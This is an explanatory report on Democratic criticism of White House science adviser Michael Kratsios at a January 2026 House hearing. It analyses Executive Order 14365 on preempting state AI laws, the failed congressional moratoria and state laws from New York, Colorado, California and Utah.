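# Democratic Criticism of Michael Kratsios over State and Foreign AI Rules and Grok, January 2026

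## The January 2026 hearing and the executive order behind it

On 14 January 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's science adviser, testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives about the administration's plans for artificial intelligence. Three Democrats criticized an executive order against state AI laws that Trump had signed about five weeks earlier. Two challenged Kratsios over federal contracts for Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Kratsios defended the order, said he had no part in buying Grok, and told the panel that the administration was also resisting AI rules abroad.

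The dispute over state laws arose because Congress had passed very little on AI by January 2026. Federal law can override state law, which lawyers call preemption, but only if there is a federal law to override it with. Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026) records Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, saying that of some 80 bipartisan proposals from a House task force, only the Take It Down Act, on non-consensual intimate images, had become law. State legislatures had meanwhile passed laws on hiring software, chatbots, deepfakes and the largest AI models. The administration calls the result a patchwork and wants to replace it with one light national rule.

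### The people and the plan

The official purpose of the Research and Technology Subcommittee's hearing was to examine the administration's AI strategy and help prepare the renewal of the National AI Initiative Act, which organises federal AI research, according to the House Science Committee's charter, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). None of the five questions listed in the charter mentions state law.

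Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired the hearing. He had led the House task force on AI with Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and their December 2024 report had a chapter on preemption, so he already had a position. He thought the federal government and the states should each have a role in regulating AI, and that Washington should draw the line between them. The ranking members, the most senior members from the minority party, were Democrats Haley Stevens of Michigan on the subcommittee and Zoe Lofgren of California on the full Science Committee. Brian Babin of Texas, the full committee's Republican chairman, also took part.

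Kratsios was the only witness. The hearing lasted roughly two hours, according to Scientific American's *The White House Wants an AI Fast Lane*. Roll Call reported in *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* that it was his first appearance on Capitol Hill since the executive order.

Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), a post to which the Senate confirmed him in March 2025. His background is in policy and investment rather than laboratory research. He took a politics degree at Princeton, spent a year as an investment banker, and later invested in and advised technology companies in Silicon Valley. He joined the first Trump administration in 2017 as deputy chief technology officer, as Hendrix (2025) noted in *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios Testifies*. He later became chief technology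 officer and then the Pentagon's acting head of research and engineering. The executive order assigns him work under his second title, Assistant to the President for Science and Technology.

The formal subject of the hearing was the AI Action Plan, the strategy the White House published on 23 July 2025. Kratsios wrote it with David Sacks, Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, according to McKenzie (2026), in *Kratsios Calls on Congress to Back Federal AI Strategy*. The 24-page plan lists more than 90 federal actions, according to Good Morning America's *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation* (2025). The actions come under three headings: removing obstacles to innovation, building data centres and the power supply for them, and selling American AI abroad while keeping the best chips from rivals. The plan also includes some safety work,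 such as federal testing of advanced models for national security risks and research into how AI systems work internally.

Under the plan's short passage on states, as preserved in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), AI-related federal money should not go to states with "burdensome AI regulations", but the federal government should also not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is to work with agencies so that they consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they award discretionary AI funding. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecoms, is to examine whether state AI rules obstruct its duties. Both ideas returned in a stronger form in December. The passage does not mention suing states.

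### Two defeats in Congress

Before the order, the administration's allies tried twice to get the same result from Congress through a moratorium, a temporary federal ban on states making or enforcing AI laws. The House passed a ten-year version in the 2025 budget bill, as The Markup reported in *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025).

In the Senate, Republicans tied the ban to money from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment Program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal fund for building internet connections. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, objected that states would have to choose between enforcing their consumer protections and taking the broadband money. The committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, which gives her side's account, lists 17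 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. Kratsios and Sacks supported the ban, as did Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). The December order that Kratsios later defended had the same goal as the ban the Senate had voted down.

The Senate voted on the moratorium early on 1 July 2025, during an all-night series of votes on amendments. Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it, adopting an amendment from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, as Reuters reported in *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025).

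Opponents of preemption like to cite this number, and Beyer quoted it at the hearing. But Blackburn had struck a deal with her fellow Republican Ted Cruz for a five-year moratorium with exemptions for certain state laws, and she turned to the amendment only after that deal collapsed, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*. The vote is strong evidence that the Senate would not accept that text that night, but much weaker evidence that 99 senators object to any federal override of state AI law.

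The House passed the restriction on state laws as part of the budget bill, but the Senate removed it before the bill became law on 4 July. *Kratsios Defends Federal AI Standards in House Science Committee Hearing*, a report on the January hearing from COSSA, an association of social science societies, incorrectly states that the restriction was enacted, possibly because the House had passed it.

The second attempt to block state AI laws used the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. In November Trump called on social media for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes. On 2 December Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the ban, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Democrats and several Republican lawmakers and governors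 opposed the idea, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025). McKenzie writes that Congress stripped the language out of the defence bill, while Quartz reported that this time the ban did not even get through the House. Trump signed the order on 11 December.

### What the December order does

The Federal Register published Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can direct federal lawyers and grant officers to act against a state law, but it cannot repeal one, and this order does not void any state law by itself.

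In Section 1, Trump argues that fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups. He also says that some state laws make companies build "ideological bias" into their models, naming only Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as an example, and that some state laws reach beyond state borders. Section 2 states the policy: the United States will keep and extend its "global AI dominance" through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Later sections use this policy as the standard for judging state laws, but the text never defines "minimally burdensome" or "onerous", its word for the laws it targets.

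The lawsuits come under section 3. The Attorney General must create an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that are inconsistent with the policy. The section suggests some legal grounds: that a state law unconstitutionally regulates commerce between states, that existing federal regulations already preempt it, or that it is unlawful in some other way "in the Attorney General's judgment". But that judgment only gets a case filed, and a court still has to agree. (The Justice Department did set up the group in January 2026; AI Law Wiki's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* lists it among the actions that followed the order.)

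Section 4 requires the Secretary of Commerce to publish a review of existing state AI laws that identifies onerous laws and laws to refer to the task force. The review must list any law that requires AI models "to alter their truthful outputs" and any law that may force AI companies to disclose or report information in a way that violates the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. It may also praise state laws that help innovation.

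Section 5 ties federal funding to state AI laws in two ways. First, Commerce must issue a notice making states with onerous laws on its list ineligible for non-deployment funds, the BEAD money left over once network construction is paid for. This puts only the leftover money at risk, not the whole $42.45 billion, and the restriction applies only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Second, every federal department and agency must review its discretionary grants, where officials have some choice over who gets the money, and determine whether it can attach a condition. States without a conflicting AI law would have to refrain from enacting one, and states that already have one would have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasts. This second provision is looser and potentially wider because it covers any law that conflicts with the order's policy, even if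 the law is not on the Commerce list.

Section 6 requires the FCC chairman to open a proceeding on a possible federal standard for what AI developers must report and disclose about their models, which would override conflicting state laws. The order does not require the FCC to adopt the standard.

Section 7 directs the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to issue a policy statement explaining when the federal ban on deception preempts a state law that requires changes to a model's truthful outputs. The reasoning seems to be that if a state makes a model give a false answer, it is making the company deceive its customers, which federal law forbids.

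Section 8 is the only part of the order that calls for legislation. It directs Sacks and Kratsios to jointly draft a legislative recommendation for a uniform federal framework that preempts conflicting state laws. The draft must not propose to override otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on computing and data centre infrastructure (other than general permitting reforms), on a state's own purchase and use of AI, or on "other topics as shall be determined". As written, these exceptions limit the draft bill but not the lawsuits or the Commerce list. Section 9 ends with standard wording that agencies must act "consistent with applicable law", so the order gives them no power that Congress has not given them.

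Counting from 11 December, the timetable looks like this:

| Section | Who acts | Deadline | Kratsios's role in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: lawsuits | Attorney General | Task force by 10 January 2026; no date for any suit | One of four White House advisers, from time to time |
| 4: list of state laws | Secretary of Commerce | 11 March 2026 | One of four White House advisers |
| 5(a): broadband money | Secretary of Commerce | 11 March 2026 | None |
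| 5(b): other grants | All departments and agencies | None | None |
| 6: disclosure standard | FCC chairman | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list | None |
| 7: truthful outputs | FTC chairman | 11 March 2026 | None |
| 8: draft legislation | Sacks and Kratsios | None | Joint author |

The Commerce list determines which states the broadband notice must exclude, though the list and the notice are due on the same day. The FCC's deadline also doesn't start running until Commerce publishes the list. Legislation, the step that could displace state laws across the board, is one of the two steps with no deadline.

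At the hearing, Beyer asked Kratsios what part of the Constitution gave the director of OSTP the power to overrule state legislatures. Kratsios answered that he was not responsible for that and that the Secretary of Commerce draws up the list "in consultation with me". He is right about the text of the order, which gives him no decisions to make under sections 3 and 4. However, the Commerce Secretary has to consult him on which laws to list, and the task force has to consult him on which ones warrant a challenge. When Beyer asked whether he would have a say in the criteria, Kratsios called it "a process to be determined". Sacks has the broadest role of any adviser in the order, with a part in every row of the table except the broadband notice.

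### One state law, step by step

At the hearing, Beyer gave a few examples of state legislation, including a New York law that requires disclosure when someone is talking to a chatbot. The law is a good test of how the order would work in practice, partly because it is so modest.

The law is also narrower than Beyer's description. It covers only an "AI companion", which Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines as a system designed to simulate a sustained human relationship. The system must remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings, and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. The definition excludes customer service bots and tools sold mainly for research or efficiency.

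New York requires the operator of an AI companion to tell users, in speech or writing, that they are not communicating with a human. The operator must give this notice at the start of an interaction, though once a day is enough, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues (New York State Senate, *Notifications*, 2025). The operator must also have a protocol for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*). The law took effect on 5 November 2025, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day (Mitrani, *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*).

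If the administration wanted to eliminate this notice, Commerce would first decide whether the law belongs on its list. The truthful outputs category is a poor fit, because the notice adds a true sentence and doesn't change the model's other answers. The category for unconstitutional disclosures fits better, but Commerce would have to take the view that making a company tell users they are talking to a machine may violate the company's right to free speech. Otherwise, it could call the law onerous, a term with no definition. Even if Commerce listed the law, New York's companies would still have to give their users the notice, because the list has no legal force against a state.

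The Justice Department could sue with or without the list. It would have to persuade a federal court that the notice unlawfully burdens commerce between states, conflicts with an existing federal regulation, or breaks some other law. New York's law defines a user as someone using a companion "within the state", which would help the state answer a claim that the law reaches beyond its borders. Unless a judge blocked the law, the state's attorney general could keep enforcing it.

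Federal funding could be used to pressure New York into dropping the notice. If the law were on the list, the state would become ineligible for its share of the leftover broadband funds, as far as federal law allows, and the legislature would have to decide whether keeping the notice was worth losing the money. Separately, a federal agency might offer New York a grant on condition that the state sign an agreement not to enforce the notice for the life of the grant. Funding pressure is the only way the rule could stop operating without action by a court, a regulator or Congress, and it would require New York's consent.

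The FCC chairman would have to open the proceeding, the commission would have to adopt a standard, and that standard would have to conflict with New York's. A federal rule about what developers publish on their models would not obviously conflict with a reminder to users of AI companions that they are not talking to a human. The FTC route looks even weaker. Its policy statement is about laws that make models alter truthful outputs, so somebody would have to argue that the reminder is deceptive even though it is plainly true.

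The remaining way to override the New York law is through Congress. Sacks and Kratsios could propose a bill to do so, which both chambers would have to pass and the president would have to sign. It is unclear whether the child safety carve-out would prevent this, since the New York law protects users of every age.

New York's other AI law, the RAISE Act, looks far more like the kind of law the order was meant to target. It requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose their safety measures. The governor signed an amended version on 19 December 2025, eight days after Trump's order, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. But Beyer's example was the companion law, on which the order has very little effect.

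### How the two hours went

The hearing transcript shows a less sustained Democratic attack over state laws and Grok than press accounts suggest. Twenty-two members spoke, eleven from each party. Lofgren, Beyer and Luz Rivas of California attacked the order. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina asked what a "truthful output" is and how the administration would determine the truth, and Kratsios referred her three times to an OMB memo. Lofgren and Laura Friedman of California raised the Grok contracts. The other six Democrats brought up neither subject.

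No Democrat at the hearing attacked the administration's campaign against foreign AI rules. Lima-Strong writes in an introduction to the transcript that Kratsios came "under fire" over both state and foreign regulation, but in the transcript Kratsios himself brought up the foreign rules. He did so in his opening statement, which matches the written text (Kratsios 2026, in *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*), and again when David Rouzer, a North Carolina Republican, asked about obstacles to innovation.

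Even the members who criticized the order spent much of their time on other things. Rivas talked mostly about AI literacy and turned to the order in her closing remarks, but she did not ask Kratsios about it. Lofgren's prepared statement, Lofgren (2026), in *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, raised two main concerns, the order and the government's purchases of stakes in private companies, including nearly 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel. She called these purchases socialism. She did not bring up the Grok contract until her questions.

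Cuts to science agencies were the most persistent complaint, and Government Executive's *Democrats question White House tech lead on how workforce churn will impact* (2026) focused on them. Stevens objected to the administration's proposed $325 million cut to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards for AI, though McKenzie reported that spending bills pending in Congress would keep NIST's funding roughly level. The loss of staff is harder to dismiss. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, who once worked at OSTP, said that NIST had fired more than 400 people and asked how that squared with a drive to recruit technologists into government. Kratsios replied that he saw these as separate issues and was not familiar with the particular firings. George Whitesides of California called what had happened to American science "reprehensible".

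Foushee asked Kratsios why the Commerce Department had cancelled a $285 million semiconductor institute in her district when the AI Action Plan calls for more AI in chip manufacturing. He did not know the details and promised to ask. Bill Foster of Illinois, a physicist, pressed him on the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, saying the chips could help design nuclear or biological weapons. Kratsios answered that China already has chips that can do such work.

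Suzanne Bonamici of Oregon pointed out that the plan relies on the Department of Education while the administration is trying to close it. Sarah McBride of Delaware asked about the strain data centres put on local power and water. Whitesides also asked what plan there was for AI systems that improve themselves. Kratsios said that federally funded research could help, but that regulating "hypothetical harms" might do more harm than good.

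Much of this was fairly friendly. McBride was promoting a bill she had written with Obernolte, and Foster offered help on standards for AI agents. Before he brought up the Constitution, Beyer told Kratsios that he would love to work with him on a federal framework, calling it "a plea and an offer". Kratsios said he would love that too. Roll Call noted that Kratsios did not specify what the national standard would cover or when the White House would send Congress its proposal.

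## The Democrats' case against the order

Lofgren, Rivas and Beyer each attacked the order briefly, without setting out a full argument. Their speeches combine three claims: that the order is unlawful, that overriding state laws is unwise while Congress has nothing to replace them with, and that the effort serves large technology companies. A person could accept any one of these and reject the others. For example, Congress could pass a moratorium that was lawful but unwise.

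### What each of them said

Lofgren's main objection was that the order lets the administration, rather than Congress or the state legislatures, judge which state laws are too burdensome and then redirect billions of dollars accordingly. "I think this order is unconstitutional," she told the subcommittee. She did not cite a clause of the Constitution or a court case, but her objection is about the separation of powers.

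Lofgren then argued on policy grounds that Congress should not stop states from protecting their citizens while it passes nothing itself. The written version of her speech, published by the House Science Committee's Democrats, includes a sentence she did not deliver, which says that without a federal framework "we should be encouraging states to experiment". Justice Louis Brandeis suggested in 1932 that a state could serve as a laboratory, trying out a policy without risk to the rest of the country. That is true only if the policy's effects stay within the state, and Trump complains in the order that some state AI laws reach beyond state borders.

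Rivas, an engineer and former state legislator, called the order the newest version of the moratorium that Congress had dropped from the 2025 budget bill. She said it would withhold essential broadband money "at the whim of the Trump administration", which she accused of using federal funds as a weapon against the president's perceived enemies. She described the plan as "another handout to billionaire tech bros" that did nothing for working-class families. She wanted Washington to learn from states such as California instead of punishing them.

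Calling the order a moratorium overstates it, since a state can keep all its AI laws if it is willing to risk a lawsuit and lose some federal money. But Rivas's comparison fits the order's condition on discretionary grants quite well, because a state that accepted the condition would be agreeing by contract not to enforce its AI law while the grant lasted.

Beyer was the friendliest of the three, but he asked the sharpest question, about the constitutional powers of the OSTP director. The question was slightly misdirected, since the order gives nobody at OSTP the power to overrule a legislature. His stronger argument was that Congress had enacted one of about 80 bipartisan proposals, and given that record he thought it "really inappropriate to hamstring the states who may be teaching us" how to write good AI law.

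### Beyer's four state laws

Beyer gave four examples of what the states were doing. Each was a few words long, and he did not name the statutes.

Beyer said Colorado was trying to stop AI from discriminating in hiring. The law also covers housing and education, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025), so it protects more people and places duties on more companies than he suggested. It is the only state law that the order names, which makes it the best of his four examples of what the administration wants to remove. It is also an awkward example, because Colorado's Democratic attorney general, Phil Weiser, wants the law changed. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*, Weiser wrote that it had "much room for improvement" and complained of the costs it puts on businesses that use AI in areas like hiring.

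Beyer said California "wants transparency on AI models", which is fair but groups several duties together. Insurance Journal reported that from 2026 the state would require companies to disclose information about their models' training data and provide a way to detect AI-generated content. The largest developers would also have to explain how they plan to reduce catastrophic risks. In September 2025, California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) describes as imposing safety and accountability measures as well as transparency. The detection requirement also goes beyond transparency because companies have to supply a working tool.

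His New York example, the AI companion law, is much narrower than the general chatbot rule he described.

The Florida example is the hardest to match to a specific measure. Beyer said the state was prohibiting apps that produce sexualized nude images, apparently of minors (the transcript has "mirrors"), but he did not say which measure he meant. Governor Ron DeSantis had recently proposed an "AI Bill of Rights" that would strengthen protections against explicit material, as The Capitolist reported, but in December it was still only a proposal.

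If Beyer meant minors, this was his weakest example against the administration. Kratsios replied that the legislation he was drafting would leave lawful state child safety laws alone. A ban on apps that undress adults would have been harder to answer because, as MeriTalk noted in its report on the hearing, the order has no matching exemption for deepfake laws. Even the child safety exemption would not stop the Justice Department from suing a state.

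### The governor and the attorneys general

Lofgren and Beyer both cited DeSantis, a Republican, and Lofgren put a letter from 36 attorneys general into the hearing record. The letter and the DeSantis remark she quoted predate Trump's signing of the order.

Trump announced on 8 December that he would sign a "ONE RULE" order that week. Hours later DeSantis responded on X that an executive order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action", according to Route Fifty's *‘AI Week’ crashed by Trump-DeSantis battle over regulation* (2025). He added that Congress could "theoretically" do so through legislation, Michigan Public (2025) reported. On 15 December, after the signing, he again said that an executive order could not block the states, telling an audience at Florida Atlantic University that Florida had a right to regulate AI, according to Fox Business' *DeSantis says Florida can regulate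 AI despite Trump’s executive order*.

The Democrats represented DeSantis fairly, but his point supports their case less than it seems to. Obernolte, who was defending the order, also told the hearing that preemption required Congress. Nobody there claimed that the president could cancel a state law by executive order. The dispute was over whether the president may use lawsuits and federal money to make states give up laws that he cannot cancel, and DeSantis's post does not address that. DeSantis also had a stake in the outcome, since he was promoting AI rules of his own.

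Other Republicans also had doubts. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, wrote that he would have preferred an order that did not bar state laws, Michigan Public reported. At the hearing, Mike Kennedy, a Utah Republican, praised his state's regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test AI products under lighter rules, and asked how Washington could work with states like his. Kratsios said he wanted more states to take this approach, according to Route Fifty's *House hearings highlight AI divides*. His answer suited Utah but would not reassure a state whose laws restrict companies.

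The attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders on 25 November 2025, when Republicans were considering putting a ban on state AI laws in the defence bill. Two Democrats, from New York and North Carolina, and two Republicans, from Utah and New Hampshire, led the effort. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposes federal ban* lists signers from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, so Lofgren's "36 state attorney generals" is slightly inaccurate. *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority*, from the law firm Cohen Seglias, counts 22 Democrats, 11 Republicans and three independents among the signers. Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee signed, along with California and Massachusetts.

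Eighteen states did not sign, including Texas, Florida, Colorado and Beyer's own Virginia. Officials in at least two of these states also opposed a ban. Colorado's Weiser wrote his own letter against it, and Florida's DeSantis had rejected it publicly.

The signers began with harms they said were already happening: scams that use faked relatives to target elderly people, chatbots that feed delusions, and inappropriate conversations with children. They then listed state responses to such problems. Some states had passed laws against deepfakes, AI-driven spam calls and software that landlords use to set rents, and most of the twenty states with comprehensive privacy laws let people opt out of high-risk automated decisions. The attorneys general argued that a broad federal ban would leave states unable to respond quickly to new harms. It would also stop states from enforcing existing laws, according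 to the law firm Kelley Drye in *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban*.

The coalition offered to work with Congress on federal AI rules but objected to a ban without them. Jeff Jackson, North Carolina's attorney general and one of the coalition's four leaders, said Congress could not fail to protect people itself and then "block the states from stepping up" (North Carolina Department of Justice, *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Opposing Potential Ban*, 2025).

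Lofgren accurately described the letter as opposing "slapdash" federal preemption. It is good evidence that law enforcement officials in both parties thought it would be dangerous to ban state AI rules without federal rules to replace them. But the arguments the association reported are about public safety, and the ban was one that Congress itself would have passed. The letter therefore does little to support her claim that the president's order is unconstitutional.

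### The evidence for each claim

The Democrats had made their legal case more fully in writing than they did at the January hearing. On 26 November, when a draft of the order was already circulating, Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, and 80 House colleagues wrote to congressional leaders to oppose both the draft and the ban in the defence bill. Six of the eleven Democrats who spoke at the hearing had signed the letter, including Rivas and Beyer, but Lofgren and Stevens had not.

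The signers wrote that Congress authorised and funded the broadband programme to get more people online. They argued that making a state give up its AI laws to receive the money would attach an unrelated condition to it. Weiser called withholding the funds "unlawful and unconstitutional" and said Colorado would go to court if the administration went ahead. At another hearing in the same week as Kratsios's testimony, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said Congress has never given the FCC the power to preempt state AI laws, Route Fifty reported.

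These objections apply to different parts of the order, so one could succeed even if another failed. The plan to sue states is probably the hardest part to call unconstitutional in itself, because a judge has the final say on each law. Lofgren's statement does not distinguish between the lawsuits, the funding conditions and the FCC proceeding.

The claim that the order is unwise depends much less on the Constitution. It rests on how little Congress has passed, so a serious federal law would largely answer it. Matsui and her colleagues supported the claim with a Gallup survey in which 80 percent of American adults, and 79 percent of Republicans, said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security. That is strong evidence that people want rules, but the result as the letter reports it does not show whether they want those rules to come from the states or from Washington.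 A supporter of a single national standard could cite the same number.

The claim about large companies had the least evidence behind it. Rivas offered none at the hearing, although some exists. Microsoft and Meta had backed the 2025 moratorium. Wisconsin's attorney general, Josh Kaul, thought the later attempt would also benefit big companies. He accused Congress of preparing to sacrifice the public's interests "in order to benefit big tech" (Wisconsin Department of Justice, *AG Kaul Pushes Back on Potential State AI Law Ban*, 2025).

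The letter Rivas signed in November partly undercuts the charge that the order is a gift to big AI companies. To show that California's SB 53 was reasonable, Matsui and her colleagues noted that Anthropic had endorsed it, that OpenAI was "pleased" with it and that Meta had called it "a positive step". If some of the biggest AI companies were content with one of the country's most prominent AI laws, removing it would not help them much. They might still prefer one federal rule to many state ones, and OpenAI's praise was specifically for a path towards "harmonization with the federal government". Earlier in the hearing, Kratsios had argued that large companies cope best with a patchwork of state laws because they can afford the lawyers. Rivas did not respond to that argument.

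### Where they part

Lofgren said that some California bills went beyond what a state should do, and that the governor had vetoed them with the support of the state's congressional delegation. She did not name the bills. She wants a state's own governor and legislature, not the Justice Department, to correct state laws that go too far.

Beyer came closer to the administration's position. He told Obernolte he agreed that nobody should want a "Tower of Babel" of state laws once the country has a meaningful national framework. Both men accept that federal law should eventually override at least some state AI rules, but Obernolte wants the federal government to "go first" and mark out which areas are left to the states, while Beyer wants the states to stay free to act until it does. Weiser holds nearly the same view as Beyer. He would accept preemption by a strong federal law if state attorneys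 general could enforce it, and he too worries about a "patchwork quilt" of obligations.

Rivas offered no terms on which she would accept preemption. She rejected both the moratorium and the use of federal money to pressure states, and she treated California as a model. The November letter promises cooperation on "robust federal legislation" and praises SB 53 partly because the law could fit with later national standards, but its signers did not say that a federal law should replace California's.

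California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed the joint letter and also wrote his own, in which he asked that any federal AI law be "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could add stricter rules. Under such a law, companies could still face the differing state laws that Beyer hoped a national framework would end.

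## The administration's case for one national rule, and the evidence on small companies

Kratsios gave his main argument against state AI laws in his first answer of the hearing, after Obernolte asked where federal rules should end and state rules begin. He said he had worked with start-ups in Silicon Valley, and that people tend to miss that "the deep-pocketed, large big tech companies" cope best with a patchwork of laws. Anyone starting a new business, he said, would have to comply with 50 sets of AI rules, which he called "anti-innovation". Rivas later made the opposite claim about the same companies when she described the order as a handout to billionaires.

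The argument depends on fixed costs. Suppose complying with one state's AI law costs $20,000 in legal advice and paperwork, regardless of a company's size. Complying with ten such laws would cost $200,000, which a company with thousands of employees could easily afford but which could prevent a start-up from hiring another engineer. A restaurant chain can delay these costs by opening in one state at a time, but a company that sells software online may have users in most states within weeks. If it can't afford several versions of its product, it will probably build one that meets the strictest state's law, and that state's legislature will in effect set the rule for users everywhere. This is the most sympathetic version of Trump's complaint about state laws that reach beyond state borders.

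State legislatures enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50 percent more than the year before, according to a tracking firm that S&P Global cited. But the number of laws is a poor measure of the burden on a start-up. A law about a state agency's own use of AI counts toward the total but costs a start-up nothing, and complying with two states' laws may cost a company little more than complying with one if both require the same document.

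### Regulation by use

Rouzer asked whether the lack of federal preemption was the main hurdle to innovation. Kratsios said it was "certainly up there." He wants regulators to handle AI according to its use, with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) continuing to regulate medical diagnostics that use AI and the Federal Aviation Administration continuing to regulate drones. He rejected "one-size-fits-all" regulation and cited the European Union's AI Act as an example of it.

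There is a good case for having each sector's regulator oversee AI in its own field. The same model can write a birthday card or help read a chest scan, but only a mistake on the scan could kill someone. The FDA already employs people who can judge whether a diagnostic works. Kratsios also told McBride that there was an "unfortunate overemphasis" on evaluating a handful of the most advanced models, since most industries will use smaller models adapted to particular jobs. He thought NIST could help most by working out how to measure any model, so that a bank or a hospital could test its own. Obernolte similarly wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the NIST office that tests models, to provide a "regulatory toolbox" so that each sector's regulator doesn't have to invent its own tests.

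IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, took these remarks as a sign that Kratsios could accept some AI regulation as necessary. That seems right, and it makes his position more moderate than opposing all rules.

However, a preference for regulating by use doesn't settle who should write the rules. States can also regulate by use, and they increasingly do. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported that state lawmakers had retreated from wide-ranging bills that governors had vetoed or otherwise derailed, and had returned with narrower ones on matters such as how chatbots deal with children and how employers use AI.

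Colorado made a similar change. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the law that Trump had singled out in the order. The old law regulated "high-risk" AI systems, while the new one covers automated tools that materially influence consequential decisions about consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it. Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the new law makes allowances for insurers, creditors, health organizations and medical devices regulated by the FDA, the agency Kratsios used as his example.

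His approach also leaves gaps. While the FDA approves certain medical devices before they are sold, no federal agency does the same for AI companions. Developers' plans for preventing catastrophes also don't fall within any one sector. If Congress overrode state laws on these subjects and relied on existing regulators, there might be no specific rules for them. Kratsios did not tell the subcommittee who would be responsible for either area.

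### Obernolte's two lanes

Kratsios presented the order partly as an invitation, saying he looked forward to working with everyone on the committee on the bill that he and Sacks were to draft. Trump writes in the order that the eventual framework should protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyright and safeguard communities. He presents the lawsuits and funding conditions as a stopgap against the "most onerous and excessive" state laws until Congress acts.

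Obernolte relied heavily on this part of the order. He said it explicitly acknowledged that Congress had to act and that the president could not do the job alone. He said Washington "needs to go first" by defining what counts as interstate commerce under Article I of the Constitution. Only the federal government would regulate within that area, and states would be free to experiment outside it. Mike Haridopolos, a Florida Republican, endorsed the idea later in the hearing.

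This position is more careful than the order's because it leaves states a definite area to regulate. It also answers part of Lofgren's objection, since Congress rather than the Justice Department would set the limits on state law. But Obernolte went too far in saying that everyone believes in the two lanes, because Rivas had offered no terms for a federal lane that would displace California's laws.

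Interstate commerce does not clearly divide federal from state authority over AI, because nearly every AI product crosses state lines as soon as somebody puts it online. Congress could use that test to claim authority over almost all AI regulation or very little of it, and the Constitution would not determine which. When Obernolte asked Kratsios where the guardrails should be, Kratsios named only the three subjects that the order had already listed as carve-outs. He did not say which subjects belonged to the federal government.

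Obernolte has since been more specific. The FRONTIER Act, his bill with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would bar new state obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The National Governors Association also wants to divide the work, with a federal framework for national risks and states protecting consumers, workers and children, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in November in *‘Humans must stay in control’*. Dividing the work by type of harm is probably more useful than asking what crosses a state border, though a chatbot that harms children in every state would still be both a national risk and a child protection issue.

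### Utah as the model state

When Kennedy asked about Utah's regulatory sandbox, the administration replied that a national framework should encourage sandboxes.

Lima-Strong's transcript attributes this reply to Obernolte, while Route Fifty attributed it to Kratsios. Kratsios is much more likely to have said it, because Kennedy had asked him the question and the reply includes the phrase "sensible national policy framework", which he used repeatedly that day. The transcript includes a warning to check quotations against the official audio.

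The praise fits the argument against a patchwork of state rules reasonably well, since a sandbox lowers the cost of starting up. A state that wants to add a rule is a harder case, and Utah became one within a month.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google executive, had introduced HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act. The bill would have made companies building the most advanced models publish safety and child-protection plans, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. It also would have protected whistleblowers and imposed civil penalties on companies that failed to comply. On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent Utah's Senate majority leader a memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). In the memo's single sentence of argument, the office said the White House was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill" that went against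 the administration's AI agenda.

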